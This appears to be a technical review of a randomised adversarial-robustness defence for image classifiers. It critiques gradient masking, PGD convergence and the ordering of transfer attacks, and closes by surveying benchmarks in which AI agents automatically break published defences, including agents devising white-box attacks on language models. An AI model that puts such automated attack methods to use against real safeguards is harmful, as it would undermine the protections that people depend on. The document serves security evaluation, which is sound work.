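The paper correctly notes that Square Attack leaves a higher accuracy than AutoAttack, which is the expected order when gradients are informative. However, the transfer attack in the last row breaks this order by a wide margin. Its images were altered using a different network, without any knowledge of the defence, yet they fooled the defence more often than any white-box attack did. For at least 5.5% of the images, an adversarial example exists that 100 steps of PGD did not find. The same happens with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where accuracy is 82.11% under PGD and 78.52% under the transfer attack.

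The paper acknowledges the ℓ∞ result and says that stronger adapted attacks may lower accuracy further, but its headline figure is still 76.63%, which it presents as 5.34 points better than the best earlier randomised defence. The transfer result is already below that defence's 71.29%, although that figure also comes from AutoAttack and may be too high.

PGD had not fully converged either. The paper takes the steady fall in accuracy as a sign of useful gradients, but under the 2019 checklist, accuracy should level off as steps are added. Going from 10 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 1.90 points, and going from 50 to 100 still lowered it by 0.41. If the drops keep shrinking at this rate, many more steps would lower accuracy by perhaps another half a point, so the number of steps explains little of the gap to the transfer attack. More likely, the gradients misdirect PGD, or averaging them over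 only five random draws leaves too much noise.

The results without pretraining support the same conclusion. Accuracy was then 64.98% under AutoAttack and 67.05% under the transfer attack, which is the expected order. Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 under the transfer attack, so much of the apparent gain may come from gradients that became harder to follow.

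The paper does not combine the attacks' results image by image. The transfer and AutoAttack figures allow a combined accuracy anywhere from about 60%, if the two attacks broke no image in common, to 70.59%, if the transfer attack also broke every image that AutoAttack broke. An evaluator could find the exact figure by comparing saved lists of the images each attack broke.

A version of the defence with the randomness switched off had 76.81% accuracy under attack, so randomness is probably not the main obstacle to the attack. AutoAttack's standard package would be a good test of this version, because it includes targeted attacks, which the package for randomised defences lacks. In a table of exploratory runs, two runs with identical listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%. Either the table omits a difference between them, or the measured robustness varies greatly between training runs.

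The evidence shows only that the defence's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, with no lower bound above zero. The defence may still be useful, since even 60% would be remarkable without adversarial training.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) make a related argument for a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classification. They tried several adapted attacks, including one that replaces the compressor's gradients with those of a network trained to imitate it, and concluded that masked gradients do not explain the robustness they measured. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best versions of the defence kept about 21% accuracy with a ResNet classifier. The variety of attacks is a strength, but the default was only 10 steps of PGD. The same number had made Ensemble Diversity look 48% accurate, so it would be worth repeating the strongest attacks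 with 100 and 1,000 steps.

### AI agents that break defences

AI agents have begun to automate adapted attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must alter the images. It succeeds if accuracy on the altered images falls below half of the clean accuracy.

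In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51, or 21%. The benchmark divides the work into four stages. The agent got 31 defences to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, succeeded with a one-step attack on 13, and succeeded with a full PGD attack on 11. It never found a remedy when the gradients existed but pointed the wrong way.

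Many of the agents' failures were unrelated to the defences' robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of TensorFlow, an old software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Agents did much better on the course exercises, where the best result was 75%.

The conference version followed in July. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that an agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the exercises, and that a combination of several agents broke 37% and 87%. These models are now well over a year old, so the figures almost certainly understate what agents can do in late 2026. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks were stronger than more than 30 existing methods.

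Adding an agent to an evaluation is cheap, at between about $0.50 and $4 per attempt on each defence in the March tests. A separate script can check that every altered image is within the budget and run it through the original defence, so the evaluator doesn't need to trust the agent's account. Any confirmed error then goes into the per-image count with the others. If the agent breaks nothing, its log may show whether it ever obtained a working gradient. A run that failed because a software library was missing should not be reported as an attack that the defence withstood.
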